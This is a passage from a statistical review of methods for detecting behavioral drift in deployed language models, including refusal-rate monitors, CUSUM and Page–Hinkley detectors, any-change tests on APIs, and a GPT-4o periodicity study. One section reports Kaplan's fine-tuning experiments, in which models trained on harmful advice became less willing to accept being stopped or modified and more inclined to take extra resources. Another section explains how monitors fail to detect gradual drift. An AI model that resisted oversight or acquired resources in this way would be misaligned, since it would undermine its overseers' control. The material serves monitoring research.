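An operator could use the same method for refusals. Suppose a language model refuses 20% of requests about drug doses and 2% of all others. If one request in six is about drug doses, the overall refusal rate is 5%. If that share rises to two in nine, the overall rate rises to 6%, although the model treats each category as before. If the operator subtracts each category's expected refusal rate from the observed rate, the average difference is still zero. The adjustment does not account for changes within a category, such as users asking about more dangerous drugs.

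Clinical models also affect the outcomes that monitors use to judge them. If a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, and doctors respond with treatment that prevents half of the events, the chart will show an event rate of 10% and the model will appear to overestimate risk. Users of a language model can also respond to refusals, for example by rewording their requests, which changes the later refusal rate even though the model has not changed.

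### Change detection for language models

Xie proposes that operators treat scored interactions as a time series, estimate how the scores normally behave, and raise an alarm when they depart from that for long enough. Scores depend on earlier ones because users adapt to earlier answers, so Xie suggests looking for changes in how each score is distributed given what came before. Drift also has more sources than in the classifier literature, since search systems, tools and refusal policies can all change around a model. Xie's paper does not test the proposal on data.

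He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, tested a CUSUM on language models, though on accuracy instead of refusals. Several companies often serve the same open-weight model, and the quality varies. One Llama model scored between 56% and 96% on a set of math problems, depending on the provider. The researchers built a system that sends requests to cheap providers and uses a CUSUM of right and wrong answers to detect any provider whose accuracy drops.

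After each answer, this CUSUM adds the logarithm of how much likelier that answer is under the lower accuracy than under the original one. The alarm threshold is h = log 100, or about 4.6. If the probability of the monitored outcome changes from p by a small amount Δ, each answer adds about Δ²/(2p(1 − p)) on average, so the delay is roughly

2hp(1 − p)/Δ²

A CUSUM tuned to a jump in refusal rate from 5% to 6% would need about 4,400 responses to detect it, or nine days at 500 responses a day. A half-point jump would take four times as long to detect, about 35 days. In simulations by He and colleagues, the detection delay closely followed the more exact version of the formula behind these estimates.

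Gradual declines were harder to handle than sudden changes. He and colleagues replayed recorded answers with artificial changes and counted how often their detection system used a provider that had fallen below the required accuracy. With sudden changes, this happened for 1.3% of requests, against 1.4% for the best competing method. With a gradual decline, the figures were 5.3% and 1.3%. They also ran the full system on real providers for 36 hours and 538 requests, but no provider's quality collapsed, so the run didn't test the CUSUM on a real drop.

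Two other findings concern measurement errors. In one simulation, the judge marked 90% of a failing provider's wrong answers as correct, and the system sent that provider about 37% of requests. Using test questions with known answers and auditing 5% of the answers sent to users reduced that share to about 7%. In an early live run, He and colleagues set the answer-length limit too low, which cut off a strong model's reasoning and made the model look badly degraded. A CUSUM would have treated that mistake as a change in the model.

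### A public tracker with a moving baseline

AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a website that tests commercial models and runs Page–Hinkley on their daily median scores for coding, reasoning and tool use. On November 8, 2026, the site was monitoring 25 models with 75 detectors, and none of the detectors had raised an alarm. The site tracks refusals separately and excludes the affected sessions from the quality scores.

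The test's settings determine what the absence of an alarm means. For coding and reasoning, the tolerance is 0.01 and the alarm threshold is 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, as these values suggest, a sudden five-point drop after a long stable period adds about 0.04 a day toward the threshold and causes an alarm in about eight days. A gradual decline that starts on the first day and reaches five points after 90 days takes about 82 days to cause one, because the running average falls too. A one-point decline over 90 days would never cause an alarm without noise, because the gap to the running average stays below the tolerance. The site tuned the settings on past scores so that ordinary fluctuations would not cause alarms. If those scores included slow declines, the settings may prevent alarms for similar declines too.

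The site also runs two short tests every hour to catch sudden failures. When it inserted a fall from 100 to 50 points into past data, the hourly check detected the fall in all 22 trials, with a median delay of four hours. A 50-point fall is far larger than the drifts that matter for a refusal rate.

Xie cites Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) on the related problem of monitoring groups of AI agents with control charts. A fixed baseline raises alarms when agents legitimately adapt to their work, while a moving baseline shifts with slow changes and so misses them. The data don't show which changes are acceptable, so an operator has to decide that before choosing a baseline.

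### Accuracy as a forecasting series

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) applies standard forecasting methods to the accuracy of language models. It plots accuracy against the date of the test material, such as the year of a news article. The models stay fixed, so any trend comes from the questions. Two GPT-5.6 models were less accurate on newer material in a test of scientific citations, but more accurate on newer material in a test of news questions.

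Across 19 open models and 12 data sets, the most recent year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all past years. This is good evidence that a confounder can be persistent enough to forecast. A monitor that keeps adding fresh questions would show the same movements, and its users could mistake them for drift.

### The missing application

No published study appears to have run Ljung–Box or another portmanteau test on the refusal, sycophancy or tool-misuse rate of a deployed language model. Several studies have used similar methods for other purposes. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) checks residuals for autocorrelation to judge whether scientific data invented by a language model behave like real measurements. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) finds wave-like autocorrelation in the residuals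 of language models' forecasts, a sign that the forecasts missed seasonal patterns.

In the study of brand recommendations, Żatuchin comes closer to a residual test by comparing the first and second halves of the repeated answers. This can reveal a lasting shift but, unlike a residual test, ignores the order of the answers within each half. Researchers have also run a HAC trend test on GPT-4o and the Page–Hinkley test on judges' scores, but these are designed to detect a trend or a shift in level, not leftover autocorrelation in general.

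The false-alarm and detection rates for Ljung–Box in the running example therefore come from theory and simulation. An operator who wants to use the test on a real refusal rate would first have to measure how often it rejects during periods when the model, its settings and the judge stayed the same.

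## Experiments with model changes of known size

When a test flags a change in a commercial model, outsiders can rarely find out whether the model did change. Several research groups have therefore changed models themselves and counted how often a test detected the change. Some of these experiments test whether a particular behavior, such as refusal, has become more or less common. Others test for any change in the model, including changes no user would ever see.

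### Training on rising doses of bad advice

Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on 6,000 medical questions with answers. A chosen share of the answers, called the dose, gave subtly harmful advice. Kaplan measured drift as the change in how often the model gave an acceptable, or "aligned", answer, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. This comparison removes the effect of fine-tuning itself.

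Thirty test questions asked whether the model would take more resources or access than its task required. Another thirty asked whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. A third test used 35 harmful requests.

In Kaplan's null test on 40 configurations, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero twice for self-interest, once for oversight and never for harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two such errors per category. The judge gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it rescored them, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

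The minimum detectable drift depended on how much the answers varied. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering, it gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, and the minimum was about 3 points. With reasoning off, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 85% of the time and Llama about 63%, and the minimum rose to between 6.5 and 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points. None of these tests could have detected the one-point refusal drift in the running example.

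Readings of the same unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, and asking more questions would not remove this error. In one comparison the gap was 2.8 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan left out replies that took no clear position, so it may partly reflect how the judge labels unclear answers. An operator comparing readings from two servers could have mistaken the gap for drift.

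The table shows the change in aligned answers on the self-interest questions, in percentage points.

| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

### Why reasoning hid the drift

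At a dose of 75%, the same Qwen weights showed 30 points of drift with reasoning off and almost none with it on. Kaplan offers three explanations, and more than one may be right.

One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers directly and left its behavior after reasoning mostly as the developer had trained it. Another is that reasoning makes the original safety training influence the answer more. A third is a ceiling effect, since reasoning made every version more aligned, including the one trained only on correct advice, which leaves less room for differences between versions. But a ceiling effect can't account for most of a 30-point gap.

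Two experiments help to separate these explanations. In the first, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed length. At the 75% dose, drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, although the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. In the second, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots. Drift was 15 points with the dots, 23 with nothing before the answer, and 5 with real reasoning. So the content of the reasoning seems to matter most. Having a reasoning phase at all may also reduce drift, but the evidence for that is weaker.

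Fewer than 2% of replies contained misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model did not seem to be planning harmful answers and then hiding them.

For monitoring purposes, the reasoning setting is part of the deployed model. If an operator shortened or disabled reasoning to save money, behavioral scores could change by tens of points overnight with no change in the weights. Someone monitoring the model who had tested it only with reasoning on would have had no warning that the scores could change this much.

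Monitoring one behavior can also miss a change in another. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice didn't make either model more self-interested, but it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but the results agree with earlier findings that training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

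### A sequential test with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let an auditor check for a change after every batch of prompts. The baseline model and the current model answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier batches, then bets on how the two scores will differ. If b is the baseline's score and b′ the current model's, each prompt multiplies the auditor's wealth by

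(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The wealth is an e-process, so an auditor who declares a change when it reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The tolerance ε is the largest distance between the two sets of scores that the auditor will accept. This distance is the largest difference in average φ that any allowed network could produce. At ε = 0, the test checks for any change in the distribution of scores, even if the average stays the same.

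In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

They next fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation or describing computer code. They set the tolerance, ε = 0.0038, by measuring how much toxicity changed when they varied only the sampling settings, including the temperature. The test flagged all five versions every time. The version trained partly on code and stereotype detection became more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less.

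For translation, the researchers set the tolerance to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt, which raised the average quality score from 0.168 to 0.177. They then swapped in a different model that scored 0.297. The test detected the swap in nearly every run after 100 prompts, but this change was far larger than those a monitor usually has to detect.

Detecting a change in a rare yes-or-no behavior takes much more data. If the baseline model refuses 5% of prompts and the current one refuses 6%, even the best possible bet increases the wealth by only about 0.05% per prompt. Reaching a wealth of 20 therefore takes about 6,200 prompts, or 12 days at 500 a day.

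A tolerance makes this worse, because the formula divides the wealth by e^ε at every prompt. With ε = 0.0038, the wealth would not grow until the refusal rate passed about 8%, although the distance between 5% and 6% can be as large as 0.01. A tolerance that works for toxicity scores could therefore hide a substantial change in refusals.

Another, more basic difficulty in setting the tolerance ε is that the auditor's choice depends partly on how many responses are used to estimate the distance. When Richter and colleagues estimated the distance to some altered models, the estimate kept rising as they added data, up to the full data set.

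### Tests for any change at all

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sources of text have the same distribution. Their method needs a measure of similarity between two responses to the same prompt, for which they count the positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is

average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

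If one model produced both samples, responses are as similar between the samples as within them, and the statistic is close to zero.

With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models the researchers had compressed or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical signature). Its power was much lower against the mildest compression. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning on computer code was detectable even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia, which suggests that an auditor doesn't have to guess which topic a change will affect.

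Chauvin and colleagues get more information from each response by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. Some providers return these on request. The auditor sends the letter "x" ten times on each of two dates, asking for one token of output each time. The auditor then averages each candidate token's log probability for each date and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic S is the average of these differences over all tokens.

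A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. It pools the 20 readings, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original.

To compare methods, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered variants of each of five models, or 290 in total. Some variants were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with a single example per step. Others had random noise added to their weights, or some weights set to zero. The researchers scored each method by its AUC (0.5 for guessing), which is the probability that comparing an altered model with the original gives a higher test statistic than comparing the original with itself.

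| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU subset | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. Log-probability tracking also detected smaller changes, reliably finding the removal of about 0.1% of the weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and about half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and, in this benchmark, changed the model far less.

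Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method, B3IT, that needs only the output. It relies on prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If g is the difference between their scores and T the temperature, the model picks the first with probability

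1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At a perfect tie, the probability is 50%. If a small update moves g from 0 to 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, a change too small to detect with a few samples. At a temperature of 0.01 it becomes 73%, and at 0.001 it is almost 100%. The auditor finds prompts near a tie by sending many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that give different answers.

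B3IT then tracks five of these prompts, with 50 reference answers to each and three new answers at every check. On an extended TinyChange benchmark with nine models, it reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, also run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

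### From a changed model to a changed behavior

These tests detect any change, so they can't show whether a model now refuses more often. TinyChange defines a change by how the researchers altered the weights, so a variant counts as changed even if its refusal rate is identical. An operator who investigated every alarm would spend much of their time on harmless updates. But a monitor that measured only behavior would have passed Kaplan's 75% model with reasoning on, although the model's weights had changed enough to produce a 30-point drift with reasoning off.

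What a test detects depends on what it compares. Gao and colleagues note that their method can compare right-or-wrong labels instead of text. With a refusal label, the statistic for a single prompt estimates the squared difference between the two refusal rates. Averaging this over prompts still doesn't test for a change in the overall refusal rate, because a rise on one prompt and an equal fall on another both add to the average instead of cancelling out. The same is true of the algebra test in the table, which averages the absolute change in accuracy on each question.

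A negative result applies only to the prompts the auditor used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to companies that resell access to well-known models, cautions that failing to find a difference does not certify that a reseller serves the genuine model. Likewise, first-token methods can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes responses shorter.

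The two kinds of test are most useful together. An any-change test on a fixed prompt isn't affected by what users ask, so an alarm gives the operator a likely date for a change in the served system. The operator can then compare refusal rates before and after that date, which needs weaker evidence than a sup-F search over all dates. If the any-change test raises no alarm while the refusal rate on live traffic climbs, a change in the users or the judge becomes more likely. A period without alarms also supports the assumption that the model was stable while the operator measured a baseline.

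### Planted changes in a stream of data

Most of these experiments compare two fixed versions of a model, but a monitor has to find a change at an unknown time in a continuing series. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) comes closer to this by replacing the judge after 300 of the 1,200 items in each stream. The monitor repeatedly had the judge score answers that people had already rated, and the new judge's average scores differed from the old judge's by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

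An ordinary 5% test, repeated after each new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams with no change. A Page–Hinkley detector, with its threshold set on separate unchanged streams, raised false alarms in only 8% of unchanged streams, but it also detected the new judge only 8% of the time. An e-process raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams and detected the new judge in 97% of cases. This is strong evidence against repeating an ordinary test. But Li introduced only sudden changes and drew each rated answer at random, so the noise had no slow movements that could interfere with detection.

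*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the change to detect is a switch to harder prompts. A question-answering model receives them from step 200 onward, and the model itself never changes. An alarm is correct if the operator wants to know when the error rate rises, but it would be a false alarm in a test for behavioral drift, where the harder prompts are a confounder.

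Detectors may also fail when operators move them to a new model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM detector on conversations with GPT-4o mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The detector caught planted changes in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. This was partly due to a design error, because the detector could not raise an alarm before turn 40 but the first change came at turn 34.

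In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to gradual drift. They mixed texts from two OpenAI models and raised the second model's share in small steps, as might happen when a provider moves its users to a new version. They calculated each text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, and compared the distributions of perplexity in neighboring mixtures of 22,000 texts.

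The test detected differences of four or five percentage points in the new model's share, but not of one point. A rollout in one-point steps could therefore replace the whole model without triggering an alarm, although comparing the first mixture with the last would easily reveal the change. The results may also be too favorable. For the one-point steps, the measured distances were 0.003 and 0.004, while two independent samples of this size typically differ by about 0.008. The neighboring mixtures probably shared most of their texts, which would have removed much of the noise present in live monitoring.

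### The missing experiment

None of these experiments introduces a slow, steady change in a behavior rate while a confounder also slowly changes that rate. Without such an experiment, nobody can measure how well the Ljung–Box test or a trend regression distinguishes drift from a confounder on real responses.

Researchers could run such an experiment with two versions of an open model, the original and one fine-tuned to refuse more. Suppose the fine-tuned version refuses five percentage points more often on every kind of prompt. Each day for 90 days, both versions answer the same large set of prompts on the same servers, and an unchanged judge labels the responses. The researchers then build the monitored series by taking each response from the fine-tuned version with probability w and from the original otherwise. This raises the expected refusal rate 5w points above the original's. If w climbs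 steadily from 0 to 20%, the series contains a gradual drift of one point. If w jumps from 0 to 20% halfway through, the series contains a one-point step. If w stays at 0, there is no drift.

Mixing responses in this way gives better control than training a series of models on increasing doses. Kaplan's results with reasoning turned on show that behavior can stay flat over most of the doses and then change abruptly.

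The researchers can add a confounder by varying which prompts enter the series. In the earlier example, the model refuses 20% of requests about drug doses and 2% of all others. If the share of drug-dose requests has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points and a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.8, the refusal rate varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, just like the harmless confounder. Raising the autocorrelation to 0.95 or 0.99 would show where each test stops working. The experiments should include every type of drift both with and without the confounder.

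The experiment has to run in real time because busy servers, software updates and judges that grade in batches may add slow, unplanned noise. Drawing at random from refusal labels collected once would be equivalent to simulating coin flips, so it would only repeat the theoretical results. TinyChange doesn't cover slow noise either. It imitates other users' traffic by mixing in random requests, which does not reproduce a server that is busier for weeks at a time.

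Running 20 separate series of 500 responses a day for each of the two versions would require 20,000 responses a day, or 1.8 million over 90 days. Chauvin and colleagues collected about as many in their survey of commercial endpoints, though their responses were only one token long. If a test's true false-alarm rate is 5%, four or more false alarms in 20 independent series would occur less than 2% of the time. The experiment could therefore reveal a badly miscalibrated test, such as a trend regression that ignores autocorrelation. The series should run on several servers, because series on the same server would share its slow noise.

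Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. In theory, Ljung–Box's rejection rates for the one-point drift and the harmless confounder differ by only six percentage points. Confirming a gap that small would take about 1,000 series of each kind, so experimenters would have to use the live data mainly to build a realistic simulation.

The researchers should fix all thresholds on one model before testing them on others. The main result for each test would be how often it rejects when there is drift, compared with when there is only a confounder. They should also rerun every test after subtracting the expected refusal rate for each category of prompt. The difference between the two runs would show how much an operator gains by recording what users ask for.

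## Repeated measurements of deployed models on fixed prompts

Outsiders can't deliberately introduce changes into a commercial model, but they can ask it the same questions repeatedly. Most published studies of this kind compare results from only two dates. The series closest to the running example is a three-month record of scores from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### One physics question for three months

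Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, put one physics question to GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They used the same dated snapshot of the model, a temperature of 1 and an identical prompt throughout. The question has four statements about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs, and the model had to pick the correct ones. Only one is correct. The model earned 25 points for each statement it rightly picked or rightly left out, up to 100. A program scored the answers, so there was no judge whose standards could shift. The series contains 6,930 answers from 693 points in time and is complete except for a gap of about a day.

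The average score was 63.2. To look for drift, Tschisgale and Wulff fitted a straight line to the ten-answer averages and calculated HAC standard errors with lags of up to seven days. The fitted line changed by about 1.4 points over the whole period, which is not statistically significant (t = −1.01, p = 0.30).

They don't say how large a drift the test could have missed, but the trend formula gives an estimate. The ten-answer averages had a standard deviation of 8.3 points. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the total drift would be

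8.3 × √(12/693) ≈ 1.1 points

The minimum detectable drift is 2.8 times that standard error, or about 3 points. The published slope and t-value imply a larger standard error of 1.4 points, which would raise the minimum to 4 points. Slow movement in the scores may have inflated the HAC estimate, or the estimate may be noisy because it includes 56 lags. With the larger standard error, the data rule out a drift of more than about 3.8 points in either direction.

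This is fairly good evidence that the snapshot's score on this question was stable, but a behavior monitor usually needs to be more precise. With 80 answers a day, this design could detect a gradual rise of about 2.5 points in a 5% refusal rate over the same period, but by then the model would be refusing 50% more often.

### Do daily and weekly cycles explain a fifth of the variance?

Tschisgale and Wulff found no trend, but they report that the model's performance rises and falls in cycles. They used spectral analysis, which describes a series as a sum of waves and measures the strength, or power, of each frequency. They divided the series into overlapping segments of 175 measurements, about 22 days each, and averaged the results across segments to get the power at 88 frequencies.

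To find which frequencies were stronger than chance would explain, they shuffled the series 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. A frequency counted as significant if its power was higher than in 95% of the shuffled series. Six frequencies met this threshold, and their combined power was 20.3% of the variance of the ten-answer averages.

Tschisgale and Wulff interpret the six peaks as a daily rhythm that changes over the week, perhaps because providers save computing power when their servers are busy. They expected such a rhythm to produce peaks on either side of 24 hours. If a daily wave grows and shrinks once a week, the series contains a product of two waves, which equals a sum of two others:

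cos(a) cos(b) = ½ cos(a − b) + ½ cos(a + b)

When a is one cycle a day and b is one-seventh of a cycle a day, the two new waves have periods of 28 and 21 hours. The 24-hour peak can be weak or absent.

The following checks use only the paper's published figures but do not appear in the paper. They suggest that sampling noise could explain nearly all of the variation.

The simplest check compares the variance of the averages with what sampling alone would produce. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the ten answers in each batch are independent, their average has a variance of

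0.260² / 10 = 0.00676

The variance of the averages in the paper is 0.0829², or about 0.00687. After sampling noise, only about 2% of that is left for cycles, drift and everything else. A 95% interval for the share of real variation runs from zero to about 12%. If cycles made up 20% of the variance on top of the sampling noise, the standard deviation of the averages should have been about 0.090 instead of 0.083. The 20% share and the standard deviation of 0.083 could both be right only if the ten answers in a batch varied less than independent draws.

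Noise alone could produce six peaks because the threshold applied separately to each of 88 frequencies. Pure noise would cross it about four times on average, and six or more times in over a quarter of series. Each crossing adds at least 3% to the "explained" variance, because the threshold is about that high, so four or so false crossings would appear to explain about 15%. By the same approximation, nearly half of pure-noise series would contain a peak at least as high as the strongest one observed, at 21 hours.

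The method also seems to overstate each share. Tschisgale and Wulff gave less weight to the measurements at the ends of each segment to reduce distortion there, and this spreads each wave's power over neighboring frequencies. If they scaled the power as their units suggest, the power at all 88 frequencies would add up to about 150% of the variance, so the six peaks would account for about 13.5% of the total instead of 20.3%.

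The peaks match the proposed rhythm only in part. The table lists each one with the cycle that Tschisgale and Wulff connect it to.

| Period of the peak | Period of the proposed cycle | Power as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 7 days | 3.7% |
| 5.5 days | 7 days | 3.1% |
| 30.9 hours | 28.0 hours | 3.3% |
| 21.0 hours | 21.0 hours | 3.9% |
| 9.6 hours | 11.2 hours | 3.3% |
| 8.6 hours | 8.4 hours | 3.0% |

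The peaks at 7.3 days and 21.0 hours fit the predicted cycles well, and the one at 5.5 days could be spillover from a weekly cycle, since 5.5 days is the next point on the frequency grid. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that limited resolution and spillover also explain why a peak appears at 30.9 hours instead of the predicted 28.0. But a true 28-hour cycle would appear mainly at the grid's 27.6-hour and 29.2-hour points, with less than 1% as much power at 30.9 hours as at 27.6. For the 9.6-hour peak, they cite a predicted cycle of 9.2 hours. This looks like a calculation error, because 2 + 1/7 cycles a day corresponds to 11.2 hours.

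Their general formula also makes a match easy to find. It allows any whole number of cycles a day, plus or minus any whole number of cycles a week, so it predicts a cycle at every multiple of one-seventh of a cycle a day. Every frequency on the grid is therefore within about one and a half grid steps of a predicted frequency.

The hypothesis would have stronger support if Tschisgale and Wulff had committed in advance to only four periods (7 days, 24 hours, 28 hours and 21 hours). Two of the four crossed the threshold, which would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time if the frequencies were independent. This is the best evidence for their interpretation, and it is consistent with the variance check, since two weak cycles could together account for a few percent of the variance. Their explanation is also plausible, although they caution that an old snapshot may run on its own servers,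 away from the busiest models. A small weekly rhythm remains possible, but the published figures don't support one that explains a fifth of the variance.

### What the raw data could settle

Tschisgale and Wulff's data are public, so anyone can test the claim more directly. One option is to compare the spread of scores within each batch of ten with the spread between batches, which replaces the approximate variance check above with an exact one. Another is to keep their shuffling method but record the highest peak across all frequencies in each shuffled series. A peak in the real data would count only if it exceeded 95% of those maximums, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

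An analyst could also look for cycles in the first six weeks and check whether they continue in the last six. A real cycle should keep both its period and its timing. For example, if Mondays are worse than Fridays in the first six weeks, they should still be worse in the last six. Averages for each hour of each weekday are too noisy for this check. Each of the 56 combinations rests on about 125 answers and has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so noise alone would produce a gap of roughly 11 points between the best and the worst.

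A Ljung–Box test would also be informative here if it covered a whole week, or 56 lags. If six cycles each made up about 3% of the variance, their autocorrelations would be small at any single lag but would add up over the week, and the test would detect them almost every time. Finding no significant autocorrelation would therefore be strong evidence against cycles of the claimed size. The test would detect two cycles of 2% each only about 40% of the time.

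The same test would be poor at detecting gradual drift in this series. On the three-hourly averages, with ten lags, it would detect a three-point drift about 8% of the time. Using daily averages reduces the noise and raises the detection rate to about 31%, the same as in the running example, but would hide any cycle shorter than two days. An analyst therefore has to choose the time step based on the pattern of interest.

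### Hourly tracking of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same GPT-4o snapshot from June to December 2025 as part of their hourly survey of 189 endpoints. They tracked first-token probabilities instead of scores, so sampling randomness did not affect their measurements. They found no change in the snapshot during that period, which includes all three months of the physics series.

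They set a strict rule for flagging changes because they could not tell when real changes happened. They flagged a change between adjacent sets of 24 readings only if their test statistic, the average absolute difference in log probability, was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The second condition protects against false alarms on endpoints whose readings always fluctuate a lot.

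The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Rates differed widely between providers. Fireworks had nine in 4.1 endpoint-years, and Chutes had 11 in 13.0. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights. Public weights let users check what a model is, but a provider can still change how it serves the model.

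Most of these changes remain unexplained. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two said they could not share details, though one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. At least one flagged change was probably harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests an update to the software that converts tokens to text.

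As noted earlier, comparing adjacent sets of readings misses gradual drift. If the log probabilities move steadily by a total of D over N days, the averages of two adjacent 24-hour windows differ by only

D / N

A total change of 1.0 multiplies or divides a token's probability by 2.7. If that change is spread evenly over four months, the daily difference is about 0.008, far below the threshold of 1.0. Even a ten-day rollout would need a total change of at least 10 to cross the threshold, compared with 1.0 for an overnight switch. The running average makes detection even harder because a steady drift raises the level that later readings have to exceed.

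The comparison also can't detect daily cycles. Each window covers a full day, so a 24-hour rhythm shifts both averages equally and cancels out of the difference. The survey therefore doesn't contradict Tschisgale and Wulff's claim. But its hourly readings would test that claim better than the physics scores do, because they contain no sampling noise. If busy servers switch to a version of the model that uses less compute, the log probabilities should change at the same hours each day.

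Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts as a possible improvement. Their later study, which tested 131 endpoints for prompts with nearly tied first tokens, compared new answers with a fixed set collected at the start, which avoids a moving baseline. They also cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them, even though the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. With a fault of that size, the refusal rate on affected requests would have to rise by about six percentage points to raise the overall rate by one point.

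### The cost of a long series

Long-running measurements of model behavior are rare partly because of their cost. Chauvin and colleagues describe daily-bench, a 2025 project by Jacob Phillips that ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days, for a total of about $200. A full year would have cost more than $1,800, and a survey of 189 endpoints at the same price per model would have cost about $69,000 a year.

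Stopping early is especially harmful when the aim is to detect gradual drift. By the 3/2-power rule from the section on sample sizes, the uncertainty about a trend's speed is 3.4 times as large after 40 days as after 90 days of equally frequent measurements:

(90/40)^(3/2) ≈ 3.4

With a fixed budget, running the tests less often over a longer period would usually be better for telling drift from noise. Running four rounds a day is useful mainly for finding sudden failures quickly.

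### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of a commercial model at two dates is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered the versions separately and labeled them by date, so the study measured the effect of a known update, not drift in a supposedly fixed model.

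One test measured refusal almost directly. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer, and labeled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the drop is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%, but an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.10. Without pairing the answers, a test with 100 questions can reliably detect a drop from 21% only if the drop is about 14 points or more.

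The change was much larger on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed. Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, and its answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. This check works like Kaplan's null test. Randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

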